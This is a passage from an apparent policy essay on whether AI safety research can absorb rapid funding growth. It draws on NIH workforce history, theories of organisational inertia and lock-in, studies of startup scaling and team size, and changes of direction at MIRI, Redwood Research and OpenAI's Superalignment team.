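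Luke Muehlhauser, replying for Coefficient Giving, gave several reasons why a good organisation might still lack money. It might want other donors, have received a grant recently or be waiting for a review, or its next project might fall below the foundation's standard. He also said that most of the new staff time on his team would go to developing strategy and creating organisations rather than answering applications. Creating an organisation means identifying a gap, designing a project and persuading a founder to take it on, which takes much longer than reading a proposal.

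This answers the question about staff time better than the question about delay. Temporary evaluators might shorten a waiting list for reviews, and Coefficient Giving could ask outsiders to handle renewals while its own staff look for founders. Muehlhauser suspected that people with more time and knowledge of the applicants would sometimes have decided differently from the fund, but he gave no examples, so it is hard to say how much worse quick decisions are.

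The shortage also affects what gets funded. If money grows faster than the number of grantmakers, they can keep up most easily by giving larger grants to organisations they already know rather than creating new ones. Coefficient Giving says it is shifting effort towards new projects, and it closed a call for proposals to free up staff. Yet if the budget doubled every year and the number of grantmakers grew 24%, each would have to direct about 60% more money every year. New directions would then be harder to fund, because a grantmaker must find time to study and advocate for them but can simply renew grants for established ones.

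### When trainees outgrow permanent posts

American biomedical research expanded quickly between 1998 and 2003, when Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, from $13.6 billion to $27.1 billion. The budget grew by close to 15% a year, compared with about 9% a year between 1970 and 1998, according to *The writing on the wall*. AI safety funding is growing many times faster than the NIH budget did in those five years.

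During the expansion, grant awards kept pace with applications. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) compares 2003 with the average for 1995–1998. Applications for research grants rose 43%, from 24,355 to 34,710, and awards rose 47%, from 7,080 to 10,393, so about 30% of applications succeeded in both periods. Biomedical PhD admissions rose 23% in five years. Students could not have seen from the success rate that the system was about to have too many people.

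The economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen calculated in *Be Careful What You Wish For* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2008) that the NIH's spending then fell 10.9% between 2004 and 2007, after adjusting for the rising price of research. The agency cut new awards by 20% between 2003 and 2006, while researchers who feared for their laboratories submitted more proposals. By 2007, successful applicants were submitting roughly two proposals for each award. In 2014, Alberts and colleagues put the success rate in the low teens and the number of biomedical postdocs above 40,000.

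Freeman and Van Reenen explained the severity with a model that economists use for investment in factories. A field's hiring depends on how fast it is growing as well as its size. Suppose a field has 1,000 permanent posts, 3% of the holders leave each year and the number of posts grows by 15%. It needs 180 new people that year. If growth stops, it needs 30, even though nobody has lost a post. Trainees who entered when there were 180 openings compete for 30.

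Researchers disagree about how badly the trainees fared. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* reports that the number of postdocs rose without a matching rise in permanent faculty posts. Even in an elite group who began as postdocs in 1992–1994, only 27% held tenured or tenure-track posts after eight years. But *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* reports that the number of PhDs on medical-school faculties grew 48% between 1993 and 2004, and that more of that elite group ended up in industry than in tenured academic research. Both accounts can be true because many of the new faculty depended on grants for their salaries. NIH's *Biomedical Workforce Working Group Draft Report* (2012) reports that the share of biomedical PhDs who moved into tenured or tenure-track posts fell from about 34% in 1993 to about 26%.

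The growth did not clearly make researchers less productive. Hur and colleagues found no significant overall change in postdocs' publications and conference papers. American citizens stayed longer as postdocs but did not publish more. Foreigners with permanent residence did publish more, although they stayed no longer than before. Freeman and Van Reenen saw no sharp acceleration in biomedical publications from American laboratories after 1999, but nobody knows what would have happened without the extra money. Counts of papers also don't show whether their quality changed.

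The effect on what people studied is more relevant to AI safety. Alberts and colleagues argued that low success rates made applicants, reviewers and funders cautious, so that young researchers avoided departing far from their postdoctoral work and established ones kept to methods that had succeeded before. This is the judgement of four senior scientists, not a measurement, but it is plausible, because someone who has one chance at a grant will rarely use it on an idea that reviewers may not recognise. A field that expands to explore more ideas can therefore end up exploring fewer once funding slows.

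AI safety may already have more trainees than jobs. At McAleese's growth rate, the technical workforce would add about 130 jobs in a year, or 250 if it was twice as large as he thought. About 2,000 research fellows are expected in 2026. The gap is probably smaller than these figures imply, since some fellows are still students and the new funding should create more jobs than past trends suggest. Most MATS alumni find safety work, but MATS is among the most selective programmes, so its record is weak evidence of how other fellows will fare.

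The parallel with American biomedical research fails in several ways. A biomedical scientist could spend more than a decade as a student and postdoc, whereas an AI safety fellowship lasts months. Programmes can therefore reduce their intake sooner, and a disappointed fellow loses less time. Many fellows can also earn good salaries elsewhere in the AI industry, although some of those jobs involve making AI more capable. American biomedical laboratories had a strong reason to keep recruiting trainees, who did most of their experiments for low pay. Most safety organisations depend less on fellows, and will depend on them even less if AI agents take over routine experiments.

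Biomedicine also had plenty of experienced supervisors when its money ran short, while AI safety has money but too few supervisors. The NIH's problems would be more relevant to AI safety if AI fortunes fell or donors lost interest. Freeman and Van Reenen preferred gradual growth because adjustment costs rise faster than the speed of expansion. If the cost of adding *n* people in a year is proportional to *n*², adding 100 at once costs five times as much as adding 20 a year for five years. They accepted that a sudden increase is sometimes right, and it might well be if very capable AI were to arrive within three years. But a fellow who starts today and needs three years to become a mentor would then be ready too late to train anyone else.

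## Why organisations find it hard to change research direction

Much of the case for early growth assumes that organisations can leave a research direction that fails, so that staff lose only a year or two before moving to something better. If organisations can't change direction, each new hire increases the amount of work that could be wasted. Critics of fast growth expect larger organisations to have more organisational inertia, which is the tendency to continue on a course after the reasons for it have weakened.

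### Inertia and justified persistence

A group that stays with one research direction for years may be right to do so, because hard problems take a long time to solve and people who drop an idea after one bad week never learn whether it would have worked. The AI agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested made this mistake when they gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours.

Justified persistence differs from inertia in whether new evidence would change the plan. A research lead who is persisting for good reasons can say in advance which result would make her stop, and she stops when she gets it. In an inert organisation, people find reasons why the bad result doesn't count, and the plan barely changes from year to year. Outsiders can rarely tell the two apart until a bad result comes in, which may never happen if nobody can test the direction's main claims on current models.

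An organisation can also accept the evidence for a new direction and still be right to keep its old one, because changing would take too long. Suppose the old direction produces one unit of value a year, the new one would produce 1.5, and the organisation produces nothing while it changes over. If *T* years remain before dangerous systems arrive and the change takes *c* years, staying produces *T* units and changing produces 1.5(*T* − *c*), so changing is better only if *T* is more than 3*c*. With two years left, a small group that needs six months to change should do so (2.25 units against 2), but one that has grown so large that it needs a year should stay (1.5 against 2).

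### What ties an organisation to its direction

The most obvious obstacle is having hired for one skill. An organisation that has recruited thirty interpretability researchers can't turn them into policy analysts or pure mathematicians in a few months, and many of them joined because they believed in interpretability. Managers will also ask these same researchers whether the direction is working. Changing direction is easier when staff have general engineering skills, or when their employer has other work for them. IESE Business School (2023) described research by Liinus Hietaniemi and colleagues on entrepreneurs who run several start-ups. These entrepreneurs can transfer staff if one venture fails to grow, so they lose less by hiring too many. A large AI company can also transfer staff, unlike a nonprofit with a single direction.

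A founder can make an organisation either unusually rigid or unusually quick to change direction, because the decision depends heavily on one person's judgement. Many safety organisations begin with one researcher's idea, and that researcher's reputation depends on it. Employees may hesitate to tell the founder that the idea has failed, especially if the founder also decides their pay. But a founder who does change their mind has the standing to bring everyone else along, whereas a hired director would have to persuade the board, the staff and probably the founder.

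Promises to funders can hold a group to a plan after its members have stopped believing in it. A grantee who changes direction halfway has to explain why the plan in the grant proposal was wrong. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) provides some indirect evidence for this effect. Wu and colleagues called a paper disruptive if later researchers cite it without also citing the work it built on. Among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from major government agencies, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large teams. Wu and colleagues suggested that reviewers may prefer cautious proposals, that applicants may write cautious proposals to please them, or that small teams may stick to a plan because they have to account for it. Their data can't separate these explanations. AI safety funders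 are few and often know their grantees well, so the two sides should find it easier to agree on a change, particularly if the grant's terms allow for one.

Specialised code and tools make it harder to change direction because they make the next project in the old direction easier, although the money already spent on them should not influence the decision. Suppose a team with mature software can run ten useful experiments a month in its old direction and only two in a new one, where each experiment is worth three times as much. In the first month, switching would produce the equivalent of six old experiments instead of ten. If the team eventually reached ten experiments a month in the new direction, it would produce the equivalent of 30, but a manager who judges each month separately would never switch. AI agents may reduce this effect, since they can already do much of the engineering that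 a new direction requires.

Career incentives can keep researchers in a direction even when their organisation would gain by changing it. A researcher with five papers on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gets invitations, citations and job offers because of them, and would start almost from nothing in agent foundations. Fellows have a few months to produce a paper, so they have reason to choose a method with existing tools and reviewers who understand it. These incentives do not always favour the old direction, since researchers who tested SAEs against simple probes got well-known papers out of the negative results.

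Product needs influence what a safety team inside an AI company works on. Executives will find it easiest to fund safety work that also makes the next model more useful, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. They can therefore keep a team on a direction for reasons unrelated to whether it will work on more capable systems. They can also end a promising direction because a product launch needs the staff or computing power, in which case the organisation changes direction easily, but not in response to evidence.

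### Why surviving organisations tend to be rigid

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman gave the standard account of inertia in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984). Customers, donors and staff prefer organisations that deliver reliably and can account for how they used their resources. Organisations do this through routines and settled roles, which also make them hard to change. Since unreliable organisations are more likely to close, the survivors are mostly the ones that find change difficult. On this account, inertia is a by-product of competence, so funders who reward dependable grantees will also encourage inertia.

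Hannan and Freeman defined an organisation's inertia relative to how fast its environment changes. An organisation that needs two years to reorganise is flexible in an industry that changes every twenty years but very slow in AI. They also distinguished an organisation's outer parts from its core, which consists of its stated goals, its form of authority, its main technology and the way it attracts clients and resources. A new research direction usually changes the technology and often changes the goals and the donors too, so it is far more dangerous than opening a second office. They expected small organisations to attempt such changes more often than large ones, and to shut down more often in the process.

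Later work restated the theory in formal logic. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I* (Hannan, Polos and Carroll, 2002), the risk that a change will kill an organisation rises with the significance of the change and the time spent reorganising. A companion paper, *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited III*, shows that under the theory, selection favours inertia more strongly when people are worse at foreseeing the consequences of change. This fits AI safety, where hardly anyone can foresee whether a new direction will turn out better than the old one. If the theory is right, groups that keep their research direction will tend to outlast those that change it, whether or not that direction is any good.

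These are theorems, so they are only as reliable as their assumptions. The theory is also about survival, which is a poor measure of success for a safety organisation. A group that showed that its own research direction was hopeless and then closed might have done more good than one that lasted thirty years.

### How an organisation can learn too fast

James March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) explains how ordinary learning can produce inertia. It distinguishes exploitation (refining what an organisation already does) from exploration (trying new possibilities). Exploitation brings results sooner and more reliably. An organisation that does more of whatever has worked will therefore get steadily better at its present methods until, like the team with mature software, it is so good at an inferior method that a superior one looks unattractive.

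March also built a simulation. The world in it consists of 30 facts, each of which is either +1 or −1. Fifty people each hold a belief about every fact, which can be +1, −1 or 0 for no opinion, and which they start with at random. The organisation has an official view of each fact, called the code, which starts at 0 throughout. In every period two things happen:

- Where a person disagrees with the code and the code has an opinion, the person adopts the code's view with probability *p*₁. This is the rate at which the organisation socialises its members.
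- The code moves towards the majority view of those members who are right about more facts than the code is. If those who disagree with the code on a fact outnumber the rest of this better-informed group by *k*, the code changes with probability 1 − (1 − *p*₂)ᵏ.

For example, with *p*₂ at 0.5 and a margin of three people, the code changes 87.5% of the time. The process ends when everyone agrees with the code, whether or not it is correct. March ran each version 80 times and measured how much of the world the code got right.

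The code, or the organisation's official view, became more accurate when members adopted it slowly. Members who adopt it quickly gain at first, because the code is usually more accurate than the average member. But the code can improve only through members whose beliefs differ from it, and fast learners soon stop disagreeing. The code did best when it changed quickly and members changed slowly. A mixture of fast learners (*p*₁ = 0.9) and slow learners (*p*₁ = 0.1) also did better than a uniform group with the same average. Before everyone reached agreement, slow learners contributed most of the improvement but fast learners got most of the benefit, so nobody had a personal reason to learn slowly. Similarly, a fellow who keeps arguing with a mentor may help the organisation but be less likely to get a good reference.

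Staff turnover had a similar benefit under some conditions. March replaced randomly chosen members with people whose beliefs were random, so the newcomers knew less on average than the people who had left. Moderate turnover still made the code more accurate where the organisation socialised people quickly, because a few newcomers were right about something that everyone else had wrong, but it only did harm where people learned slowly. In another version, each fact had a 2% chance of reversing in every period. With no turnover, the code improved for a while and then decayed until it was no better than guessing, because everyone had come to agree and nobody noticed that the world had changed. Replacing a tenth of the members each period prevented this. A later extension of the simulation, *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, also found that low turnover helps, as does free experimentation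 if it doesn't go too far.

This only weakly supports fast growth. Newcomers in March's simulation bring in beliefs that the organisation lacks because their beliefs are random, and he warned that turnover would help much less if recruits already resembled the organisation. Fellowships in which mentors choose the fellows tend to produce recruits like that. The simulation also replaces members without adding any, so it can't show what happens when an organisation doubles in size.

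The model has two limitations when applied to AI safety organisations. The code copies only members who are closer to the truth than it is, which assumes the organisation can identify them. In AI safety, nobody can measure who is closer to the truth, and an organisation that copied its most senior or most cited members instead could lose the benefit of disagreement altogether. The model also does not account for the harm delay can cause. Slow learning produces a better answer, but that answer is little use if dangerous systems arrive first.

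### What happened to start-ups that grew early

Young companies are the best-documented case of growth before validation. Waiting gives competitors time to copy an idea, but growing early commits people and money to it before the founders know whether enough customers want it. In *When do startups scale?*, Lee and Kim (2024) tried to find out which risk is greater, using 6.3 million job advertisements from more than 38,000 companies that opened in the United States after 2010. Companies do not announce when they begin to scale, so Lee and Kim treated each company's first advertisement for a manager or salesperson as the start of scaling.

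Start-ups began to scale after four years on average. Those that did so within 6 to 12 months of opening were 20% to 40% more likely to fail, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the business school where Lee and Kim work. The increase is relative, so if 30% of later scalers failed, for example, 36% to 42% of early ones would. Lee and Kim found no evidence that early scalers made up for this by being bought or going public more often. The pattern was especially strong among platform companies, such as marketplaces that connect buyers and sellers, although supporters of rapid growth usually cite these companies as their best examples.

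Early scalers were also less likely to run A/B tests, which compare how different users respond to two versions of a product. This fits Lee and Kim's explanation that growth cuts experimentation short. The Strategic Management Society, which publishes the journal, adds that start-ups that entered a market with no competitors tended to scale later than others, although fear of imitation is supposed to make pioneers scale quickly.

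The study does not prove that early growth causes failure. Founders who hire salespeople in their first year may be more impatient or worse at judging evidence, and might have failed however fast they grew. Lee also had a reason to expect the result he got, because he took up the question after his own start-up collapsed, which he blames on following his investors' advice to grow fast. Still, the finding is hard to dismiss because the study covers many companies and tries to measure both risks.

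The evidence on startups that grow early applies only partly to nonprofit research. A laboratory could hire sixty researchers without advertising for a salesperson, so sales hiring is a poor measure of its growth. A company with a bad idea eventually runs out of customers and money, whereas a nonprofit with a bad research direction can continue for as long as a donor believes in it. Even if early growth harmed safety organisations as much as it harms startups, fewer of them would close, and the damage would be harder to see.

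Lee and Kim advise experimenting until customers clearly want the product, then expanding. Organisations that provide a service can follow this advice. An evaluations group, for example, can find out within a year whether any AI company or government acts on its results. No such test exists for a group that works on controlling superhuman systems. An organisation that opened in 2026 and waited the average four years would also not begin to grow until 2030. Lee accepts early growth where founders want to catch a passing trend or where only a monopolist can win. An organisation that expects dangerous AI within three years could claim that its time is also limited, but that would justify early growth only if its research direction is likely enough to work.

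### Do small teams break new ground?

Wu, Wang and Evans are the usual authority for the view that small groups open new directions and large ones develop them. Their preprint covers more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. The final version appeared in *Nature* in 2019 and covers 65 million, according to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019). They scored each work with a disruption index:

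*D* = (*N*_F − *N*_B) / (*N*_F + *N*_B + *N*_R).

Here *N*_F is the number of later works that cite the work but none of its references, *N*_B is the number that cite both, and *N*_R is the number that cite only the references. The index runs from −1, when later works always cite the work together with its predecessors, to +1, when they always cite it instead.

Wu and colleagues found that as teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Single authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Large teams built on recent and popular work, while small teams drew on older and less popular ideas and waited longer for recognition. Some of the difference arose because different people do different kinds of science, but nearly two-thirds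 of it remained when the researchers compared papers by the same author in teams of different sizes and controlled for subject.

Other researchers have since disputed the result, mainly because the index depends on how many references a paper has. Suppose 60 later papers cite a paper alone, 20 cite it with one of its references, and 120 cite only a reference. The index is (60 − 20)/200, or 0.2. If the paper had listed a few more well-known references, and 200 more later papers cited only those, the index would fall to 0.1 although the paper was no less original. A longer reference list also moves some later papers from the first group to the second, which lowers the index further. Larger teams cite more references, and both teams and reference lists have grown over the decades. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), by Petersen and colleagues, found only a very small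 negative relationship between team size and disruption, which became positive at eight or more co-authors.

Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried to settle whether larger teams are less disruptive, as Wu and colleagues had found, by running every combination of the main choices an analyst could make. Of the 320 versions, 69% supported Wu and colleagues. So did 58 of the 60 that Leibel and Bornmann thought defensible, which compared each author's papers with one another and allowed for citation counts. But the effect was tiny, with each extra team member lowering the disruption score by less than 2% of a standard deviation. Team size seems to matter much less than who the authors are. The gap between teams of two and seven was about 5% on the average estimate, while the gap between a typical author and one at the edge of the most disruptive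 tenth was 30%.

*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026), a preprint from October 2026, analysed 47 million papers and reached the opposite result. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references so that teams of all sizes had similar reference lists, disruption rose with team size. They also devised an index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. The new index rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and it distinguished prize-winning and other celebrated papers from ordinary ones far better than the old index.

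Their index may reward fame as well as originality. If 10,000 papers cite a work, 1,000 cite one of its references and 500 cite both, the work scores 0.86 against that reference. If the reference still has 1,000 citations but only ten papers cite the work, two of which also cite the reference, the score is less than 0.01, even though most papers citing the work do not cite the reference in either case. Celebrated papers would therefore score well simply because they have many citations. Huang and Xie do not claim that adding authors makes a paper more disruptive.

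This literature therefore doesn't give funders a good reason to keep safety organisations small. The direction of the effect is in dispute, and the best estimates that favour small teams are too small to matter much. These studies of papers also all count authors, whereas the dispute about growth concerns whole organisations, and a laboratory with 200 staff can publish in teams of three. Wu and colleagues found exceptions to their pattern in engineering and computing, where researchers publish mainly at conferences that their data did not cover. Most AI research appears at such conferences or online.

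### Three changes of direction in AI safety

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has changed course several times. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, under another name, to build advanced AI. Within a few years he concluded that such a system would be dangerous by default, and the institute turned to making AI safe. Through most of the 2010s its researchers worked on agent foundations. In 2017 it began a second, largely private programme and hired engineers for it. At the end of 2020 it told supporters that this programme had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort.

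MIRI had a few dozen staff at most, yet it took more than three years to give up its 2017 programme and, with no replacement ready, about three more to announce a new strategy. Cryptocurrency donations worth about $20 million in 2021 helped it pay salaries in the meantime without first promising anyone a new plan. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and saw that people outside the field had become more willing to listen. Its agent foundations researchers left that year.

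MIRI's history shows that founders can abandon their own approach. Yudkowsky and his colleagues publicly gave up on work to which they had devoted much of their careers. They still believed that superhuman AI would probably be catastrophic, and their new strategy follows from that belief. Because so much of the 2017 programme was private, outsiders can't judge whether its results justified stopping or should have led MIRI to stop sooner.

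Redwood Research moved faster, changing direction twice in about two and a half years with a staff of roughly ten to thirty. It opened in 2021 and first worked on adversarial training, in which people look for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train the model on them. In 2022 it shifted much of its effort to interpretability, and by the end of 2023 its main agenda was AI control. It changed partly because the earlier work produced disappointing results and partly because its leaders grew more convinced that control was a better use of their time. Some employees left during this period. The second change seems to have been a good one by the field's own standards, since other groups have taken up control research and funders want much more of it.

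OpenAI's Superalignment team ended for a different reason. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, aiming to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. Leike told 80,000 Hours that summer that the team had about 20 people and might reach 30 by the end of the year. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and within days OpenAI had dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that OpenAI had come to prioritise products over safety and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

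No experiment had shown that the team's approach was failing. The change was quick because the company controlled the staff, computers and budget, so speed alone doesn't show that an organisation responds to evidence. The research direction continued after the team ended, with Leike joining Anthropic within weeks to work on similar problems. When an organisation stops supporting a direction, researchers can sometimes continue it at another organisation that will employ them.

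### Whether these cases answer the worry

A specialised organisation can abandon the idea it was built around. MIRI and Redwood both did so after losing confidence in their own work, and Redwood did it twice. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also moved away from SAEs after its own tests, though its members had a large employer that could keep them on.

But all of these groups were small, and Hannan and Freeman's theory predicts that small organisations will attempt major changes and sometimes break up when they do. The record is therefore what one would expect whether or not inertia grows with size. MIRI fits the theory a little less well, since it was small and well funded but still took years to change direction.

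The record is also incomplete, which makes organisations look more willing to change direction than they are. An organisation that changes direction usually announces it and explains why. One that should have changed but didn't has nothing to announce, so nobody can count how many safety groups have kept to a direction too long. Counting them would require a list of serious negative results and what each affected organisation did next, and no such list seems to exist.

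Hardly any independent safety organisations have had a hundred or more people on one research direction, which is mostly why none of that size appears to have changed direction yet. The 2026 grants could create several organisations that large. Redwood's new funding comes to about $35 million a year, which would pay for 70 people if each cost $500,000 a year, including computing. That is several times as many as the organisation probably had when it turned to control. If control research produces a serious negative result in the next few years, Redwood will have to decide whether to change direction a third time, with far more staff who joined to work on control.

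## How a whole field can settle on a direction too early

Lock-in, where a whole field stays with one research direction because groups would now lose too much by leaving, can happen even if no single organisation is slow to change. Suppose 100 groups all work on direction A. Each group's work is worth 10, plus 1 for every other group on the same direction, because the groups share tools, review each other's papers and train people whom the others can hire. Each group's work is therefore worth 109. Direction B is better, with work worth 30 plus the same 1 for every other group on it. If all the groups moved to B, each would get 129, but a group that moved alone would get only 30, so every director could be open-minded, agree that B is better and still be right to stay.

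### Increasing returns and early luck

The economist W. Brian Arthur studied how markets get into this position through increasing returns, where each person who adopts a technology makes it more attractive to the next. For example, *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, explains that a railway gains more from a track gauge if more of the lines it connects with use that gauge. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, Alfred Marshall had speculated in 1890 that such a market would go to whichever firm got a good start, but economists could not say which firm that would be. Arthur treated the market as a process that unfolds over time and is subject to random events.

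A small version of his model, with research directions in place of technologies, shows what follows. Newcomers join a field one at a time. Half of them naturally prefer direction A and half prefer B. Each values their favourite at 10 and the other direction at 7, and adds 1 for every person already working on a direction. Someone who prefers B will therefore choose A only if A leads by more than three people. Here is one run, in which chance decides who arrives when:

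| Newcomer | Prefers | Chooses | Total on A | Total on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | A | A | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | B | B | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | A | A | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | B | B | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | A | A | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | A | A | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | A | A | 6 | 2 |
| 9 | B | A | 7 | 2 |
| 10 | B | A | 8 | 2 |

The ninth newcomer prefers B but gets 13 from A and only 12 from B. From then on everybody joins A, whatever they prefer. If three of the early arrivals had come in a different order, B might have won. On average it takes 16 newcomers for one direction to get far enough ahead that everybody after them joins it.

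The field usually settles on the better direction, but not always. If 60% of newcomers prefer B, the whole field still settles on A about 16% of the time. Stronger personal preferences make this much rarer. If people valued the direction they liked less at 1 instead of 7, it would happen less than 2% of the time, because A would need a lead of ten before anyone changed their mind.

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concluded that an economy can become locked in to an inefficient path that nobody could have predicted from supply and demand, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies do not easily change. In the run above, the subsidy needed to change the path grows as more people join A. After ten newcomers, a bonus of slightly more than 3 would persuade the next person who prefers B to choose it. After another fifty have joined A,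 the bonus would have to be more than 53. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), argues that lock-in can happen even when every individual choice is perfectly rational. Foresight can make it worse, since people who expect A to win have a reason to join A before it does.

Research directions have some increasing returns, since fellows have reason to prefer methods that already have tools and reviewers. But easy discoveries run out and most of the credit goes to whoever is first, so a crowded direction becomes less attractive to anyone who wants to find something new. Arthur's result depends on increasing returns, so where the effect of crowding is stronger, we should expect newcomers to spread out. The balance probably differs by career stage, because an established researcher can more safely look for an empty field.

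### How a submarine reactor came to power cities

The standard industrial example is the nuclear reactor. A reactor needs a coolant to carry heat away from the fuel, and most designs also need a moderator, which slows neutrons so they split more atoms. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both jobs. Rival designs used gas with graphite, or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen.

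*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) uses the history of power reactors to illustrate the theory of increasing returns. Light water reactors dominated the market although they were reputed to be inferior to other technologies. Cowan traces this to the US Navy, which adopted light water early and developed it heavily for submarines. When electricity companies began to buy reactors, manufacturers therefore knew far more about light water than about any alternative. Each plant they built added to that experience, and rival technologies arrived too late to catch up.

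NEI Magazine's *Pressuring light water*, a later trade-press account, reports that gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate when civilian nuclear power was in its early years. It follows Cowan in attributing the eventual dominance of light-water reactors mostly to factors outside the technology.

It is harder to show that light water was a bad choice. Rival designs never received as much development, so nobody knows how good they could have become. Britain did persist with gas cooling, and its second generation of reactors suffered long delays and heavy cost overruns. A single standard also let manufacturers build many plants quickly, and they would have built fewer in the meantime if they had waited for all the designs to be equally developed.

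The most important point for AI safety is that the Navy chose light water for submarines, which need a compact reactor, but the design ended up supplying cities, which need cheap electricity. Reinforcement learning from human feedback similarly got its head start in chatbots, and that is no evidence that it suits much more capable systems.

### When good communication spreads a wrong answer

In Arthur's model, people stay with the leading option because others are using it. A field can also settle too early because everybody has seen the same misleading evidence. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this using a model from the economists Bala and Goyal.

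A group of doctors can treat a disease with an old drug, A, which works half the time, or a new drug, B, which is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. In every round, doctors who think B is probably better give it to a fixed number of patients, and the rest use A. All the doctors then use Bayes's rule to revise their beliefs, based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. They already know how well A works and learn nothing about B by using it, so if B is better but every doctor gives up on it, they will never find out.

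For example, suppose B works either 60% or 40% of the time, and a doctor is 60% confident that it is the better drug. She treats ten patients with B and four recover. If *k* of *n* patients recover, she should multiply her odds on B by

(0.6 / 0.4)^(2*k* − *n*),

which is 1.5⁻², or about 0.44. Her odds fall from 1.5 to 0.67, so she is now only 40% confident and goes back to A. Yet even if B really does work 60% of the time, it will cure four or fewer out of ten patients about one time in six. If she has a few contacts, her bad luck misleads a few people. If she shares her results with everyone, and nobody else has tried B that round, the whole profession may drop the better drug at once.

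Zollman compared networks where every member sees everyone's results with sparser ones, such as a circle where each member sees only two neighbours' results. The well-connected groups agreed sooner but were more often wrong. Other philosophers took this as a reason to think scientists may sometimes do better knowing less about each other's work.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated Zollman's simulations with many more settings and ran each one at least 10,000 times. Zollman had always set the success rates at 0.5 and 0.501, which makes the two options extremely hard to tell apart. With ten members who each made 1,000 trials a round, the circle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better option worked 51% of the time, and was zero from 52.5% upwards. The circle also gave larger groups little advantage. With 100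 members and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better option in 99.12% of runs and the circle found it in all of them. However, the connected group took 20 rounds on average, while the circle took 1,977.

Limiting communication therefore helps only if the group is small, each batch of evidence is small and the options are nearly equal. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think it is better for some members to keep testing an option that looks unpromising, or for the group to demand more data before it gives up on any option. Both let the group keep gathering evidence without hiding it from anyone. In a related model whose members sometimes try the option they think is worse, full communication worked better once they did so often enough. In every model they discussed, a community needs a period in which its members disagree.

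Parts of AI safety seem to fall within the narrow range of conditions where Zollman's effect appears. McAleese counted very few researchers in AI control and agent foundations, both areas have run few experiments, and no direction is clearly ahead. But Zollman's models assume that each trial of an option gives noisy but unbiased evidence of how good it is. Experiments on today's AI systems may provide little evidence about superhuman ones, however many people run them. In that case, a field could share all its results, disagree for years and still converge on the wrong direction.

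### Has interpretability already done this?

Interpretability may be a real example, though researchers dispute this. Early researchers looked for single neurons representing single concepts, concluded there were hardly any, and turned to features spread across many neurons, the kind that sparse autoencoders are used to find. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, tens of millions of dollars followed the first successes.

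Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, now argues that the field, himself included, misread the original evidence. He says concepts only seemed to be packed arbitrarily into neurons because of several ordinary, mostly fixable problems. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that roughly 90% of the neuron units he examined have one main function. If he is right, researchers gave up early on the simpler option, and most of them then, like Zollman's doctors, stopped collecting the evidence that could have changed their minds.

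In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi considers the work solid and important but overstated in places, and warns that the jump from under 2% to 90% of neurons being interpretable is not a like-for-like comparison. He also quotes an observer who noticed that the most excited people did not work on interpretability, while specialists mostly called the result fine. It is too soon to call this a case of mistaken consensus, but it shows that one person could reopen the question at a company with the money to let him spend many months on it.

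The retreat from sparse autoencoders is better evidence against lock-in, though how strong it is depends on how broadly one defines a research direction. The Google DeepMind team gave up on a particular technique, and on full reverse-engineering as its main aim, but it still studies the internals of models. A field might change its methods often without reconsidering which problem it is working on.

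### Mentors, fellows and one large funder

Most newcomers to AI safety choose from a limited set of research directions. At MATS, they apply to streams run by particular mentors, and either propose a project in the application or agree on one with the mentor after they get in. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reported spending 22 hours on the process, 13 of them on applications to individual streams. Applicants have good reason to use that time to develop an interest in the mentors' research topics.

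Some fellows later become mentors and may pass on the topics they learned. Suppose, as an idealised case, that a field begins with two mentors who work on different topics, neither of which is better. Each new mentor trains under an existing one picked at random and keeps that mentor's topic. Each topic's share of the field eventually settles, with every value between 0 and 100% equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one topic ends up with more than nine-tenths of the field. If the field begins with ten mentors on each topic, that chance drops below one in 100,000. Rapid growth from a handful of mentors can therefore let one topic dominate by chance, while growth from a broader base mostly preserves the original balance.

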